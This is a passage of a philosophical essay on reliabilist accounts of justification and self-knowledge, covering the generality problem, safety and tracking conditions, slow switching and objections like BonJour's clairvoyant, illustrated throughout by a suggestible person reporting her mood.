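In a 2012 paper, Graham had already proposed his own range of relevant conditions. He argues that natural selection or learning can give a process the function of reliably producing true beliefs. Justification then depends on how reliable the process is in normal conditions, meaning those in which it acquired that function. Athena's way of recognising barns works in normal conditions, so her beliefs are justified even when she is surrounded by façades. Fortuna's rule about yellow buildings has no comparable history of selection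 or learning.

Buijsman agrees that accuracy must not be an accident, but he doesn't think normal conditions give the right range. Developers train a classifier to reduce its errors, so it seems to have the right sort of function, but it is hard to say what its normal conditions are. If we define them as the conditions in its training data, we may leave out perfectly normal cases. Researchers found that a few pieces of black and white tape could make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. Buijsman thinks that if a car made this mistake, we should blame the data rather than say that the car had left normal conditions.

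Defining normal conditions as those the designers had in mind seems wrong, because designers can expect too much or too little of a system. The developers of the language model GPT-3 were surprised by how many tasks it could do, and it would be odd if users could rely on it only for the tasks the developers had foreseen. The everyday sense of "normal" is no better. Most faces are normal in that sense, so a gender classifier would get one middling reliability score for all of them. Buijsman finds it plausible that people may still trust the classifier about white men, since its accuracy there is not accidental but results from developers training it mainly on white men's faces.

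These objections depend on peculiarities of machine learning, and Graham's account is more natural for animals that have lived in one kind of environment for a long time. Even so, it is hard to say what Ines's normal conditions are. Perhaps she learned to report anger from adults who asked "Are you cross?" and compared her answer with her face. Then neutral questions are normal for her. But perhaps they often told her "You're not cross, you're tired", in which case suggestion was part of the conditions in which she learned. Going along with suggestions may also have a function of its own, such as keeping the peace, which has nothing to do with truth. I would expect

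 Graham's account to favour her on balance, but the verdict depends on facts about her childhood that nobody has recorded.

Buijsman can also explain what is wrong with Fortuna's belief. A barn of a different colour is only a small change, so the red barns she fails to recognise fall within the range of similar cases and count against her. Athena's case is harder for him. If the region is large and varied enough to fill that range, he has to say that her beliefs there are unjustified, though she isn't to blame for them. He accepts this, and recommends a range wide enough that a few façades down the road make no difference.

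### The purposes of the assessor

Mark Heller argued in 1995 that reliabilists don't need a fixed rule for choosing a process type. *Reliabilism and Relativism* (2015) explains his view with the example of a car that almost always starts. Its starting this morning belongs to many types, such as starting in the morning and starting after someone turned the key, but nobody has to choose between them to tell the car from an unreliable one. For Heller, the conversation determines which process "the process that produced her belief" refers to, just as it determines which cat "the cat" refers to in "the cat is on the mat".

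Conee and Feldman, quoted in Olsson's *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem* (2016), replied that conversations seldom make clear which process is meant, though they allowed that it can happen. A man might say that he has three ways of starting his old car: rolling it downhill, jump-starting it, and praying before he turns the key. If he then jump-starts it and calls the process reliable, he clearly means jump-starting. But people discussing whether someone knows something usually haven't listed any processes beforehand.

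*Reliabilism and Relativism* raises the different problem that the people discussing a belief may be mistaken. Ravonda sees a postal worker at her door in normal conditions. Others discussing her belief wrongly think the conditions were abnormal, and they settle on the type "seeing a postal worker in abnormal conditions". Heller seems committed to assessing her belief by a type it doesn't belong to.

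The paper identifies the relevant type as the one that figures in the best explanation of the belief, given the assessor's purposes. If an impatient driver crashes at a congested roundabout, both his impatience and the traffic explain the crash. His impatience is the better explanation for a jury deciding who was responsible, and the traffic is the better one for an official trying to prevent more crashes. The best explanation for the jury's purpose doesn't depend on what the jurors think. If nobody told them that the driver was reckless, they have missed it.

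On this account, whether Ines counts as knowing can depend on who is assessing her belief. For a colleague deciding whether to put off an awkward request until tomorrow, the best explanation of her belief may be that someone asked her openly and she considered how she felt, a process that scores 90. Her doctor is deciding whether to rely on what she says about her moods over the coming year, whoever has been asking. For the doctor, the best explanation may be that she forms opinions about her mood in conversation, a process that scores only 60 if half the questions are leading. The colleague can therefore truly say that Ines knows she is irritated, even though the doctor can truly deny it.

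We can understand this without contradiction in two ways. Being justified may always be a relation to a context, so that the colleague and the doctor are talking about different relations. Or it may be a single property that the belief has in one context and lacks in another. *Reliabilism and Relativism* doesn't choose between them. Either way, the colleague and the doctor could agree on every figure and on how today's question was worded. It is still strange that whether Ines knows her own mood should depend on what someone else wants to do with the information. I'm more inclined to say that she knows it today and that the doctor needs to know something else, namely how far to trust her in future.

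The assessor's purposes might also help set the minimum score, which reliabilists have trouble specifying without picking an arbitrary figure. *Reliabilism and Relativism* suggests that this too could depend on what is at stake. A score of 84 might be enough for deciding whether to invite Ines to lunch but too low for deciding whether to change her medication.

### Whether people agree about process types

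Assessors would rarely reach different verdicts in this way if they nearly always had the same process in mind. Olsson thinks they often do have the same one in mind. He draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on how people classify objects. People usually call a thing a chair, not a piece of furniture or a kitchen chair. A broad category like "furniture" takes little mental effort to use but tells you very little about the thing. "Chair" tells you a lot, and "kitchen chair" adds hardly anything. Olsson expected people to classify belief-forming processes similarly, saying "seeing" rather than "perceiving" or "seeing clearly".

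Martin Jönsson tested whether people converge on a middle level of generality when they name belief-forming processes. In the first two experiments of *A Reliabilism Built on Cognitive Convergence* (2013), people named the processes freely, and the results supported such a level. In the third, people's judgments of the processes' reliability correlated very strongly with their judgments about justification and knowledge. Olsson reports that agreement on types reached 100% for some examples. However, *Linguistic Convergence in Verbs for Belief-forming Processes* found that the verbs don't form neat hierarchies like the one from furniture to kitchen chairs. So people do seem to converge, but perhaps not for the reason Olsson gave.

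The correlation fits reliabilism, although people might also call a process reliable because they already regard the belief as justified. Convergence may not help the view that only relevant contexts count. According to Buijsman, people answered with verbs like "seeing", "hearing" and "speculating" and said little about the conditions. If asked about Ines, they might well agree that she "can tell how she feels", a description that also covers her answers to leading questions.

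Goldman put a related difficulty to Olsson. John sees Susan, but something partly blocks his view. Seeing is generally reliable, but seeing a partly hidden person is not. However, only Susan's body is hidden and John can see her face, so his belief also belongs to a still narrower type that is reliable. Olsson answers that we should check whether the narrowest type anyone has brought up is reliable, and then choose the broadest type that gets the same verdict. John's belief then counts simply as a case of seeing.

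The last step of this rule never changes the verdict, because it only selects among categories that give the same one. The verdict depends on which categories people bring up. If a colleague points out that today's question was neutral, the narrowest category is reliable and Ines passes. If the question had been leading, she would fail once someone mentioned this, but might pass among people who hadn't noticed. Olsson offers his account as a description of how people classify, and says it isn't a method for deciding who is right when they differ. In *The Generality Problem Naturalized* (2011), he compares "reliable" to words like "you" and "tomorrow", which are usable even though what they refer to depends partly on context.

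### Shrinking the range until every true belief passes

If we may leave out some of a process's failures when judging its reliability, it is hard to see why we shouldn't leave out all of them. Lyons gives the example of someone who multiplies by adding. Among positive whole numbers, this method gives the right answer only for 2 × 2. If we count only 2 × 2, the method is perfectly reliable, but Lyons thinks the person's answer of 4 is no more justified than their other answers.

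Beebe's 2004 proposal shows how this can happen unintentionally. He first requires that all the cases in a type involve minds with the same basic capacities solving the same problem by the same procedure. He then divides the type by every factor that changes the chance of a true belief. Lighting, for example, divides the type because it affects how often people recognise what they see. He calls a type homogeneous if it can't be divided further, and the relevant type is the broadest homogeneous one. In Ines's case, the rule separates neutral questions from leading ones.

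Unfortunately it doesn't stop there. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, prove that if the rule selects any type at all, every true belief comes out as reliably formed and every false one as unreliably formed:

1. Take any type T that yields some true beliefs and some false ones, with a reliability strictly between 0 and 1.
2. Let T+ be the cases in T where the belief is true. The chance of a true belief in T+ is 1, which differs from the chance in T.
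3. So T can be divided by a factor that changes the chance of truth, and it isn't homogeneous.
4. Hence any type the rule selects has a reliability of 1 or 0. It is 1 for a true belief and 0 for a false one.

Ines's 90 correct answers to neutral questions fall into one type and her 10 wrong answers into another. Her 30 correct answers to leading questions also count as reliably formed, even if she was only agreeing with what people suggested.

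Dutant and Olsson try several repairs. One is to count a factor only if it moves the type across the threshold for reliability. But if an unreliable type contains any true beliefs, T+ crosses the threshold, so the result is the same. Another is to ignore small changes in reliability. But every score is at least 50 percentage points from either 100% or 0%, so either the true cases or the false cases will still make a large enough difference, unless we ignore differences as large as 50 points.

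A better repair is to exclude factors that we can identify only by looking at the outcome. Wesley Salmon's theory of probability, which Beebe adapted, included such a condition, but Beebe left it out. Restoring it blocks the proof, but other factors cause similar problems. In one of Dutant and Olsson's examples, Smith calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. He is usually right when he is close to maples, and we can tell whether there are maples nearby without checking what he believes. So "judging trees near maples" may count as a reliable type, although his method is very poor.

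Suppose Ines agrees whenever someone suggests that she isn't irritated, and that she is nearly always calm after a good night's sleep. Then her answers to these suggestions are nearly always right when she has slept well, and we can find out how she slept without knowing whether her answer was true. But she would have given the same answer after a terrible night, so it seems wrong to say that she knew she was calm.

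Restricting the factors to natural kinds, the categories that figure in scientific laws, might exclude "near a maple". Dutant and Olsson object that different sciences use different categories and that there may be no single broadest type. The second objection seems less serious than they suggest. If a belief belongs to two homogeneous types, their overlap is part of each, and no part of a homogeneous type can differ from the whole in reliability. The two types must therefore be equally reliable, so it doesn't matter which we use. Kampa has since tried another statistical approach in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*.

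Buijsman replies to the problem of shrinking that the range must have some minimum size, and that we must choose it without looking at where the process is accurate. This rules out adding as a reliable way to multiply. Adding gives the right answer for 2 × 2, but for the similar problems 2 × 3 and 3 × 3 it gives 5 and 6 instead of 6 and 9. Graham can reply that the history of a process fixes its normal conditions, whether or not it is accurate in them now. A defender of *Reliabilism and Relativism* could say that "cases where she was right" doesn't explain why Ines formed her belief, so it can't be the relevant type for any purpose.

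However, similarity alone still counts some bad processes as reliable. Suppose a device outputs "hammer" for every picture, and today's picture shows a hammer. Most pictures very similar to it also show hammers, so the device is nearly always right about them. Buijsman's restriction on content doesn't help. It includes every picture, because the device always outputs "hammer", but the restriction on input then removes those that look different. Ines's habit of accepting suggestions likewise counts as reliable when she is calm, if her calm is part of the input.

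Buijsman can exclude both processes by requiring that accuracy be no accident, since no training or feedback has adjusted either one to the truth. His account then depends heavily on that requirement, which he leaves to be fully explained later. The most natural explanation of why the device's accuracy is accidental is that it would output "hammer" whatever was in the picture. That is a fact about how the process responds to different cases, not about its success rate over similar ones.

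### The period over which performance counts

A reliabilist who has settled on a type and a set of conditions must still say when the relevant performances take place. Frise (2017) calls this the temporality problem in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*. Storm forecasting is more accurate than it was before modern instruments, and it might become less accurate if the climate becomes more erratic. Whether it is reliable today depends on whether we count forecasts from past centuries and future ones.

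Frise describes five possible answers. He is mainly concerned with processes that many people share, but the answers can also apply to one person. Suppose that Ines answered 2,000 neutral questions about her mood before she was 25 and got 40% right. She has since answered 1,000 and got 90% right, and she will answer another 3,000 just as accurately.

| Frise's name for the account | Answers that count | Ines's result today |
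|---|---|---|
| Historical | All her answers so far | 57% |
| Proximate | Those from around the present | 90% |
| Opportune | All those up to some important date, such as that of her last answer | 73% |
| Period | Those between two fixed dates | Between 40% and 90%, depending on the dates |
| Enduring | All those up to any given time, with a good enough score at every such time | Fails, because her early score was too low |

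Frise argues that none of these is acceptable if the actual record determines whether beliefs are justified. One objection is that reliabilists could learn too much too easily. Guesses are unjustified, so on such a theory guessing must have a poor record over the relevant period. But perhaps our distant ancestors guessed very well, because their guesses drew on sensory information that hadn't reached consciousness. It would be absurd to rule this out just by reasoning from a theory of justification. For similar reasons, nobody can rule out a future in which most people live in simulations and perception mostly misleads them.

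He also objects that a single belief can make too much difference. If a process is just short of the threshold, one more true belief may make it reliable, and so help to justify itself merely by being true. The problem is worse when the range is small. If only ten of Ines's answers are similar enough to count, each one moves her score by ten percentage points, whereas one answer among thousands hardly matters. This is a reason to keep the range fairly large, besides the need to exclude multiplying by adding.

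A reliabilist can avoid much of this by counting how often Ines would be right in the relevant conditions, given how she is now. Her mistakes at 20 then don't count against her, and neither does any single answer. Frise replies that if actual performance doesn't determine reliability, it is unclear how to test for it. That seems too pessimistic, since recent performance can be evidence of a disposition without being the same thing. But the evidence goes out of date. Buijsman points out that programs for predicting demand worked well until the Covid-19 pandemic, when people suddenly bought far more face masks and hand gel, and the programs kept applying patterns that no longer held.

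## The view that nearby errors must be ruled out

A belief can come from a reliable process, in a context where that process works well, and still be true partly by luck. Suppose nine in ten people in Ines's office would have asked about her mood in a leading way, but the colleague who asked today did not. Ines answered correctly, but she could easily have been asked a question that would have misled her. Some philosophers would say her belief is justified but she doesn't know that she is irritated. On their view, a person has knowledge only if she could not easily have been in a situation where the same process would have misled her.

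To keep the cases simple, suppose from here on that Ines accepts every suggestion about her mood and uses the same process however people word the question. If the wording changed the process, her answers to leading questions would matter much less.

### Barns and relevant alternatives

The best-known example comes from a 1976 paper by Goldman. Henry is driving through the countryside, sees a barn in good light, and believes it is a barn. Ordinarily he would know this. But suppose the district is, unknown to him, full of barn façades, and he happens to be looking at a real barn. Goldman thought Henry doesn't know it is a barn, because he would have believed the same thing in front of a façade. His belief may still be justified, as Athena's was.

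Goldman explained this in terms of relevant alternatives, which are possible errors close enough to the actual case that a knower must be able to rule them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) explains that façades are usually too far-fetched to matter, so most drivers can know that they see a barn without ruling out a façade. In Henry's district façades do matter, and he can't tell them from barns.

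A façade makes Henry believe that he sees a barn when he doesn't. The leading question "You're not irritated, are you?" instead makes Ines deny an irritation that she has. It never makes her believe that she is irritated when she is calm, so on Goldman's test it doesn't threaten her belief today that she is irritated, however common the question is. "You're irritated, aren't you?" would threaten that belief if people around her often asked it, because she could then easily have believed that she was irritated while she was calm. In that case she doesn't know that she is irritated, but she does know if they rarely ask it.

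### Tracking the truth

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that knowledge is true belief that tracks the truth. In the version Michaelian gives, Ines's true belief that she is irritated is knowledge if and only if it meets two further conditions:

- If she were irritated, she would believe that she was.
- If she were not irritated, she would not believe that she was.

How often people ask leading questions such as "You're not irritated, are you?" does matter here. Suppose she notices her irritation 90% of the time when the question is neutral. If only 2% of the questions she gets while irritated are leading, she will notice it about 88% of the time. If half are leading, she will notice it only 45% of the time, so we can hardly say that she would believe she was irritated if she were. She therefore tracks her irritation when leading questions are rare but not when they are common.

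The opposite suggestion matters for the other condition. Whether she meets that condition depends on how today's colleague would have asked if she had been calm. If he would still have asked neutrally, she would probably have told him correctly that she was calm. She then meets the condition even if everyone else in the office keeps telling her that she looks irritated.

Tracking also concerns one proposition at a time, whereas process reliabilism concerns all the beliefs a process produces. Michaelian points out that, on Nozick's theory, introspection could therefore be unreliable overall and still give people knowledge of their present thoughts. Errors about the causes of one's choices would not count against a belief about what one is thinking, even if a single mechanism produced both. Conversely, a reliable process may produce some beliefs that do not track the truth.

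### Safety from error

Timothy Williamson defended a different condition, usually called safety. Roughly, someone knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. The belief that one is awake shows how safety differs from tracking. If Ines were asleep and dreaming, she might still believe that she was awake, so her belief doesn't track the truth. But at eleven in the morning, in the middle of a conversation, she could not easily have been asleep, so her belief is safe, and she seems to know that she is awake.

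There are two ways to apply safety to Ines's irritation. The first counts only false beliefs that she is irritated as errors, so "You're not irritated, are you?" is harmless again. But this version is too weak. A pupil who guesses that 7 × 8 is 56 could not have held that belief falsely, since it is true in every possible situation, yet he doesn't know it, because he could easily have guessed 54. So we should also count other false answers that the same process could easily have produced. On this second version, Ines's belief is unsafe if leading questions of either sort are common, and safe if they are rare. This version probably comes closest to the thought that she was lucky in the question she got.

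This view may be too strict, though. Ines is wrong about 10 neutral questions in 100, so if a single nearby error rules out knowledge, she may hardly ever know her mood, even in an office where nobody asks leading questions. A defender of safety can reply that most of those errors happen when her irritation is faint, so if it is strong today, she isn't close to making them.

Williamson used safety to argue that people can't always know even their own feelings. Suppose Ines's irritation fades over an hour, so slowly that she can't notice any change from one second to the next. If she knows at one moment that she is irritated, she must still be irritated a second later, since otherwise she would then be wrong in a nearly identical case while almost as confident. If being irritated always put her in a position to know it, she would still know it then, and so would still be irritated a second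 after that. After 3,600 steps, she would be irritated at the end of the hour, when in fact she is calm. So at some point she is irritated but can't know it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers reply that intense sensations are an exception, because a person is directly acquainted with them.

### When the surroundings change the thought

Leading questions change what Ines believes about her irritation but don't change the irritation itself. Some philosophers think that a person's surroundings can also change the thought she is trying to know. Content externalism is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's environment.

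The usual argument for it is based on an imaginary planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that a different chemical, twin water, fills its rivers and taps. Twin water looks and tastes exactly like water. Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth both say "Water is wet". Nothing inside them differs in any relevant way, but Oscar is thinking about water and his double is thinking about twin water. A less exotic example is that British and American speakers use "chicory" and "endive" the opposite way round, so a Briton and an American who can't tell the plants apart may be thinking about different plants when they use the same word.

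Boghossian (1989), in *Content and self-knowledge*, argued that if relations to other things determine the content of our thoughts, we could not know our own minds. His case for this included what is now called the slow switching argument. Brian McLaughlin and Michael Tye restated it in 1998, and Michaelian sets their version out in steps. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. Content externalism is true.
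2. Someone repeatedly moves Oscar between Earth and Twin Earth without his knowledge. Each time he stays long enough for his "water" thoughts to become thoughts about the local liquid.
3. Back on Earth, he thinks that water is wet. By introspection, he forms the belief that he is thinking that water is wet.
4. Given his travels, it is a relevant alternative that he is thinking that twin water is wet.
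5. Introspection doesn't allow him to rule this out, because his introspective evidence would be the same.
6. To know something, a person must be able to rule out the relevant alternatives.
7. So Oscar doesn't know by introspection that he is thinking that water is wet.

Oscar is like Henry among the façades, except that the thing he can't identify is in his own mind.

### The causal reply

Reliabilists usually reject the fifth step. If Oscar had been thinking that twin water is wet, that thought would have caused him to believe that he was thinking that twin water is wet, and he would have been right, as he is now. He can't tell the two situations apart, but he would form different beliefs in them, whereas Henry would believe "that's a barn" in front of either a barn or a façade.

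The reply depends on what it means to rule something out. In one sense, a person rules out a possibility if she has access to evidence that it is false. Larkin's *Content Skepticism and Reliable Self-Knowledge* contrasts this with an externalist sense, in which she only needs to track the truth or have a belief produced by reliable mechanisms. Oscar has no evidence that he isn't on Twin Earth, but if the causal reply is right, he can still rule out the alternative thought in the externalist sense.

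The reply also needs the premise that when someone has a thought and introspects, the thought reliably causes the belief that she has a thought with that content. Michaelian points out that defenders of the reply leave this premise unsupported. It is plausible for a simple mechanism that copies the content of the thought into the belief, but it doesn't quite establish that introspection is reliable, even about thoughts. Introspection might detect every thought people have and also produce beliefs about many thoughts they don't have, just as a smoke alarm that goes off in every fire may also go off whenever someone makes toast. A process reliabilist must rule this out and must also show that errors on other subjects come from a different process, which is Michaelian's problem about mechanisms again.

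Brie Gertler objected in 2002 that a purely causal account doesn't put people in a special position to know their own thoughts. In her example, a neuroscientist named Nora attaches a device to Nick's brain and her own. The device causes Nora to believe that Nick is thinking about gin whenever he is, and only then. If reliable causation is all that matters, her belief is as well justified as Nick's own. Michaelian accepts this consequence. The objection is serious only if self-knowledge must be better than any possible knowledge of someone else's mind, and a reliabilist has little reason to require that.

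### Burge's reply, and a problem about memory

Tyler Burge had a different reply, which Gertler preferred. It concerns judgments such as "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet". Nobody can make this judgment without thinking that water is wet, so making it is enough to make it true. The judgment contains the thought it is about, so if Oscar's surroundings change what his word "water" stands for, they change it in both at once, and the two always match. Burge therefore doesn't need to assume that introspection is a reliable causal mechanism.

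But this explains very little self-knowledge. It covers only the content of what someone is currently thinking, and "thinking" here means only having the content in mind. Oscar could judge truly that he is thinking that water is wet without believing that it is. Nor does it explain how Ines could know that she is irritated, since her belief that she is irritated doesn't contain irritation and she can have that belief while she is calm.

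Boghossian also doubted that such judgments are knowledge. Suppose that Oscar judges on Monday that he is thinking that water is wet, and that long after a move to Twin Earth he can't say what he was thinking that Monday. Boghossian argued that if Oscar has forgotten nothing, he can't have known on Monday what he was thinking. One answer is that people can lose knowledge without forgetting. Someone who knows that there is a barn nearby may stop knowing it once he enters a district full of barn façades, even though his memory is intact. Burge held that memory can preserve the original thought, so that Oscar still knows what he was thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*, philosophers also disagree about whether the move replaces Oscar's concept of water or gives him a second concept.

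### Accepting that introspection can be wrong about thoughts

The causal reply and Burge's reply both imply that Oscar judges his own thoughts correctly on either planet. Larkin argues that content externalists should instead accept brute errors, which people make though nothing is wrong with their minds. Larkin starts from the idea that someone like Oscar can acquire a new concept without being aware that he has it. If he could judge correctly that he was thinking with this concept, he would be aware that he had it. So he can't judge this correctly, and he presumably takes his thoughts about twin water to be thoughts about water.

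Larkin compares this to a teacher who knows a student called Sherry. Sherry's identical twin, Terry, starts coming to class in her place. The teacher sees Terry but isn't aware that Terry is in the class, because if he were, he would realise that something had changed.

Burge could also use the comparison to answer. The teacher can point at Terry and truly say "she is here today" without realising that Terry is new. Similarly, Oscar could use his new concept to judge correctly what he is thinking without realising that the concept is new. Larkin's argument works only if being aware of a concept includes being aware that it differs from the old one, and a defender of Burge can deny that.

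If Larkin is right about the errors, the causal reply fails, because a thought about twin water would not have produced a matching belief. Larkin adopts reliabilism about introspection and drops the demand for evidence against each alternative. A true introspective belief counts as knowledge if a reliable mechanism produced it. On this view, people lack knowledge only of the unusual thoughts that involve concepts they don't know they have. But the view also gives up much of the idea that nearby errors must be ruled out. Oscar could know that he is thinking about water even though he would have made a mistake on the other planet, just as a plain reliabilist could say that Henry knows he sees a barn.

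### Knowing what an emotion is about

In everyday life, people are more likely to be unsure what they are annoyed about than which planet their concepts come from. Herzberg (2016), in *On Knowing How I Feel About That*, applies the idea of relevant alternatives to beliefs about what one's emotions are about. Ines's belief that she is irritated about the meeting, for instance, differs from a belief that the meeting caused her irritation. In Herzberg's example, someone's belief that it is raining causes his disappointment, but what he is disappointed about is that he can't have a picnic. Herzberg sets causal beliefs aside, since there is no reason to think that people judge the causes of their emotions as reliably as they judge what those emotions are about.

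Herzberg treats an emotion directed at something as having separate parts: a feeling, a representation of what the feeling is about, and a relation that directs one at the other. On his account, Ines knows by introspection that she is irritated about the meeting if and only if she meets seven conditions, which in simplified form are:

1. She is irritated.
2. She has a thought, memory or perception that represents the meeting.
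3. Her irritation is directed at what it represents.
4. Introspection reliably carries the content of that representation into her belief, putting it into concepts if necessary.
5. She correctly identifies the feeling as irritation.
6. All this causes her to believe that she is irritated about the meeting.
7. There is no relevant alternative, meaning another combination of feeling, object and relation that would tend to give her the same belief when it was false.

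The first three conditions make her belief true. The seventh can fail because of any of the three parts. She may be unable to tell irritation from tiredness, or may think she feels ashamed of something when she merely judges it shameful. She may think a feeling is about the meeting when it only occurred during the meeting. Or she may get the object wrong, as when someone unfamiliar with music thinks he hates a style's tempo when he hates its metre. In an extreme case, a person always believes he is angry at his spouse, whatever he is angry about.

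A self-report with several parts can go wrong in more ways, but Herzberg thinks having several parts can also help. If Ines recognises her feeling as surprise, she can look for something that went against her expectations, which narrows down what the feeling could be about. Knowing what she is thinking about may also help her work out whether she feels relief or resignation. But the same connections could spread a mistake. If she mistakes tiredness for irritation, she may look for someone who irritated her.

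The seventh condition seems too strict as it stands, because it doesn't say how close an alternative must be, and almost anyone could be in some state that would fool them about what they feel. Herzberg adds that it is an empirical question whether such alternatives occur often enough to undermine our usual confidence in people's reports, but he doesn't build a frequency into the definition either.

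The view may also count the wrong errors. In another of Goldman's cases, a man sees a dachshund and believes that it is a dog. He tends to mistake wolves for dogs, and there may well be wolves nearby. He still knows that he sees a dog, because a wolf looks nothing like a dachshund. So in perception, only the alternatives that would look the same matter. Herzberg leaves out a corresponding requirement for introspection because too little is known about how finely people's concepts distinguish their feelings. Without it, Ines might fail to know that she is furious about the meeting because she sometimes mistakes a dull headache for anger. But her mistakes about weak feelings should not prevent her from knowing that she has a strong, unmistakable one.

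### Luck in one's surroundings

The demand that nearby errors be ruled out makes some self-knowledge depend on luck. Suppose that Ines moves at noon from a team that asks neutral questions to one that asks leading ones. Before and after the move, a visitor asks her neutrally how she is, and she correctly answers that she is irritated. Nothing about her differs, but she may know that she is irritated before the move and not after it, because her new team could easily have asked her a leading question and led her to answer wrongly, even though nobody has yet done so.

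How much this matters for Oscar's kind of error depends on how often people's concepts change unnoticed. Ted Warfield argued that such switches are normally too remote to be relevant, so people usually know their own thoughts. Peter Ludlow replied that switches may be quite common. For example, different groups of philosophers use "pragmatism" for different theories, and someone who moves between the groups may not notice. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* claims that the argument shows at least that people don't necessarily know the contents of their thoughts, whether or not switches are common. Sanford Goldberg thought even this concedes too much. Descartes held that he could know what he was thinking even if a demon was deceiving him about everything else, and facts about a person's travels seem equally irrelevant to whether they know their own thoughts.

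Some self-knowledge is protected from this sort of luck. Burge's self-verifying judgments are true wherever the thinker is. Alex Byrne describes a similar way of knowing one's beliefs, by reasoning from "the shop is shut" to "I believe that the shop is shut". Someone can't reason from a premise without believing it, so the conclusion is true even if the shop is open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Byrne counts such beliefs as safe, and they would be just as safe if the person kept different company. Ines has no comparable rule for irritation, so her surroundings can matter much more.

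This isn't obviously a fault. Plenty of knowledge depends on luck. Someone who happens to overhear a conversation can know what was said, though she could easily have missed it. Knowledge seems incompatible only with luck in being right, given how one formed the belief. Ines's surroundings also matter only to the extent that she can't cope with them. If she learned to notice leading questions and ignore the suggestion in them, she could know her mood at either desk.

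The more serious difficulty is saying which errors are nearby. Perhaps the new team's questions count once Ines has moved, but it is less clear whether they count while she is packing, or when she is one of three people who might have to move. Williamson accepted that there is no obvious way to specify the relevant cases without relying on judgments about what people know. That may be acceptable to someone who takes knowledge as basic, as he did, but it is a problem for reliabilists, who hoped to explain knowledge in other terms. They now need a rule for closeness as well as a rule for choosing process types.

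## The case that reliability is not enough, or not the point

On all the views so far, facts that Ines may know nothing about can settle whether she knows her own mood. These facts include how her mind processes a question, how often her colleagues suggest an answer, and what today's colleague might have asked instead. Some critics object that this leaves out her own perspective. Others accept that people often misjudge their own experience, but deny that this shows much about what they have reason to believe.

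### A clairvoyant and a suggestible reporter

Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, examines the best-known examples against reliabilism. In one, which Laurence BonJour published in 1980, Norman has a clairvoyant power that is completely reliable about certain subjects under conditions that usually hold. He has no evidence for or against the existence of such powers or his having one. One day, under those conditions, his power gives him the true belief that the President is in New York. Process reliabilism implies that the belief is justified, but BonJour thought it wasn't. He later wrote of a similar clairvoyant, Amanda, that as far as she can tell her beliefs are no better than "a stray hunch or arbitrary conviction".

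Norman's reliability is already context-relative, so his case is closer to Ines's than it may look. But Norman has no reason to trust his power and no way of telling that conditions are good today. Ines does have some reason to trust her sense of her own moods, since she has lived with it for years and other people's reactions have often confirmed it. But she may have no way of telling a neutral question from a leading one.

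The critic can object that, from her own point of view, Ines has no more reason to trust today's answer than any of her others. This is a better objection than comparing her belief to a stray hunch. She would have been just as sure if the question had been leading. If half the questions are leading, answers that seem this certain to her are right 60 times in 100, and nothing she is aware of shows that today's answer is one of the more reliable ones. Only an observer who has noted how people word their questions can tell that this answer comes from the group that is right 90 times in 100. It seems odd to credit Ines with knowledge because of something that only the observer can use.

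Peter Carruthers made a similar argument against everyone's claims to know their own attitudes directly. Patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected sometimes give made-up explanations of what they are doing, which seem as obvious to them as ordinary explanations do to other people. Carruthers concluded that nobody has a reason they can recognise for thinking that they ever know their attitudes without interpretation. Silins, in *The Evil Demon in the Lab*, replies that a reason can be good without guaranteeing the truth. If a wall looks red in what seem to be good conditions, I have a reason to believe it is red, and can know that I have this reason, even if the wall turns out to be white. This reply works well for people whose sense of what is obvious is usually right. It works less well for Ines, because her sense of what is obvious is a poor guide in an office full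 of leading questions.

### How reliabilists explain the clairvoyant

Goldman agreed that people like Norman don't seem to know, but thought he could explain why they seem not to. On his account, people keep rough mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs, based on how reliable each has proved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, clairvoyance probably reminds people of extrasensory perception, which many of them have on the bad list. They therefore judge Norman's belief unjustified, even though his power is reliable in the example. Nagel finds this explanation incomplete. In an example by Keith Lehrer, a surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head that gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. This resembles nothing on either list, so on Goldman's account people should have no clear reaction to the case, but they tend to react negatively.

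Most people have "telling how you feel" on their list of good ways to form beliefs, so Goldman's account explains why Ines seems to many of us to know her mood, but it doesn't show that we are right. Someone who had watched her agree with one suggestion after another might well move "telling how you feel" to their list of bad ways.

Lyons has suggested that a belief not reached by inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, and whose workings the person can't follow by introspection. Ines's ability to notice her feelings probably meets this condition, while Norman's power sounds more like the result of an accident or surgery. But Ines's readiness to go along with other people may have developed in the same way as her ability to notice her feelings, in which case the condition doesn't separate her good answers from her bad ones.

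Nagel has a different explanation, which does bear on leading questions. In Lehrer's description, thoughts about the temperature come into Truetemp's mind and puzzle him, but he accepts them. Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking, such as recognising a friend's face, from slow, deliberate thinking, such as long division. Deliberate thinking works on what a person is conscious of, so it is reliable only if she has relevant information in mind. We think deliberately when an odd thought makes us stop and consider whether to accept it. Truetemp has nothing relevant to consider but accepts the thought anyway, and he would have done the same if the device's readings had been too high. Nagel concludes that Truetemp's way of forming beliefs is unreliable as a whole, and that a reliabilist can therefore agree that he doesn't know the temperature.

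A critic could change the Truetemp example so that the device switches itself off whenever it becomes inaccurate. Nagel answers that we would then no longer recognise what Truetemp does as accepting a thought, because ordinary acceptance responds to what is in a person's mind, not to a hidden switch. This answer is less convincing, because a process can be reliable even if we don't recognise it.

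Still, the distinction between having a thought and accepting it is useful. When a colleague asks Ines neutrally how she is, she may simply notice her irritation, much as she would recognise a face, and then she needs no reasons she could state. If someone asks "Are you sure?", she has to deliberate, and how well she does depends on what she can call to mind. A leading question may have the same effect. The irritation comes to mind, but she stops to consider it and gives too much weight to what the colleague seems to expect. In that case her bad answers come from deliberation that her good answers don't involve, so the bad answers don't count against the good ones.

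BonJour could say that Ines need not actually deliberate. On this version of his view, her belief is justified only if, on reflection, she would have good grounds for endorsing it. But small children would have no such grounds, and the demand threatens the same regress as before, which Nagel treats as an objection to it.

### Being right about how one knows

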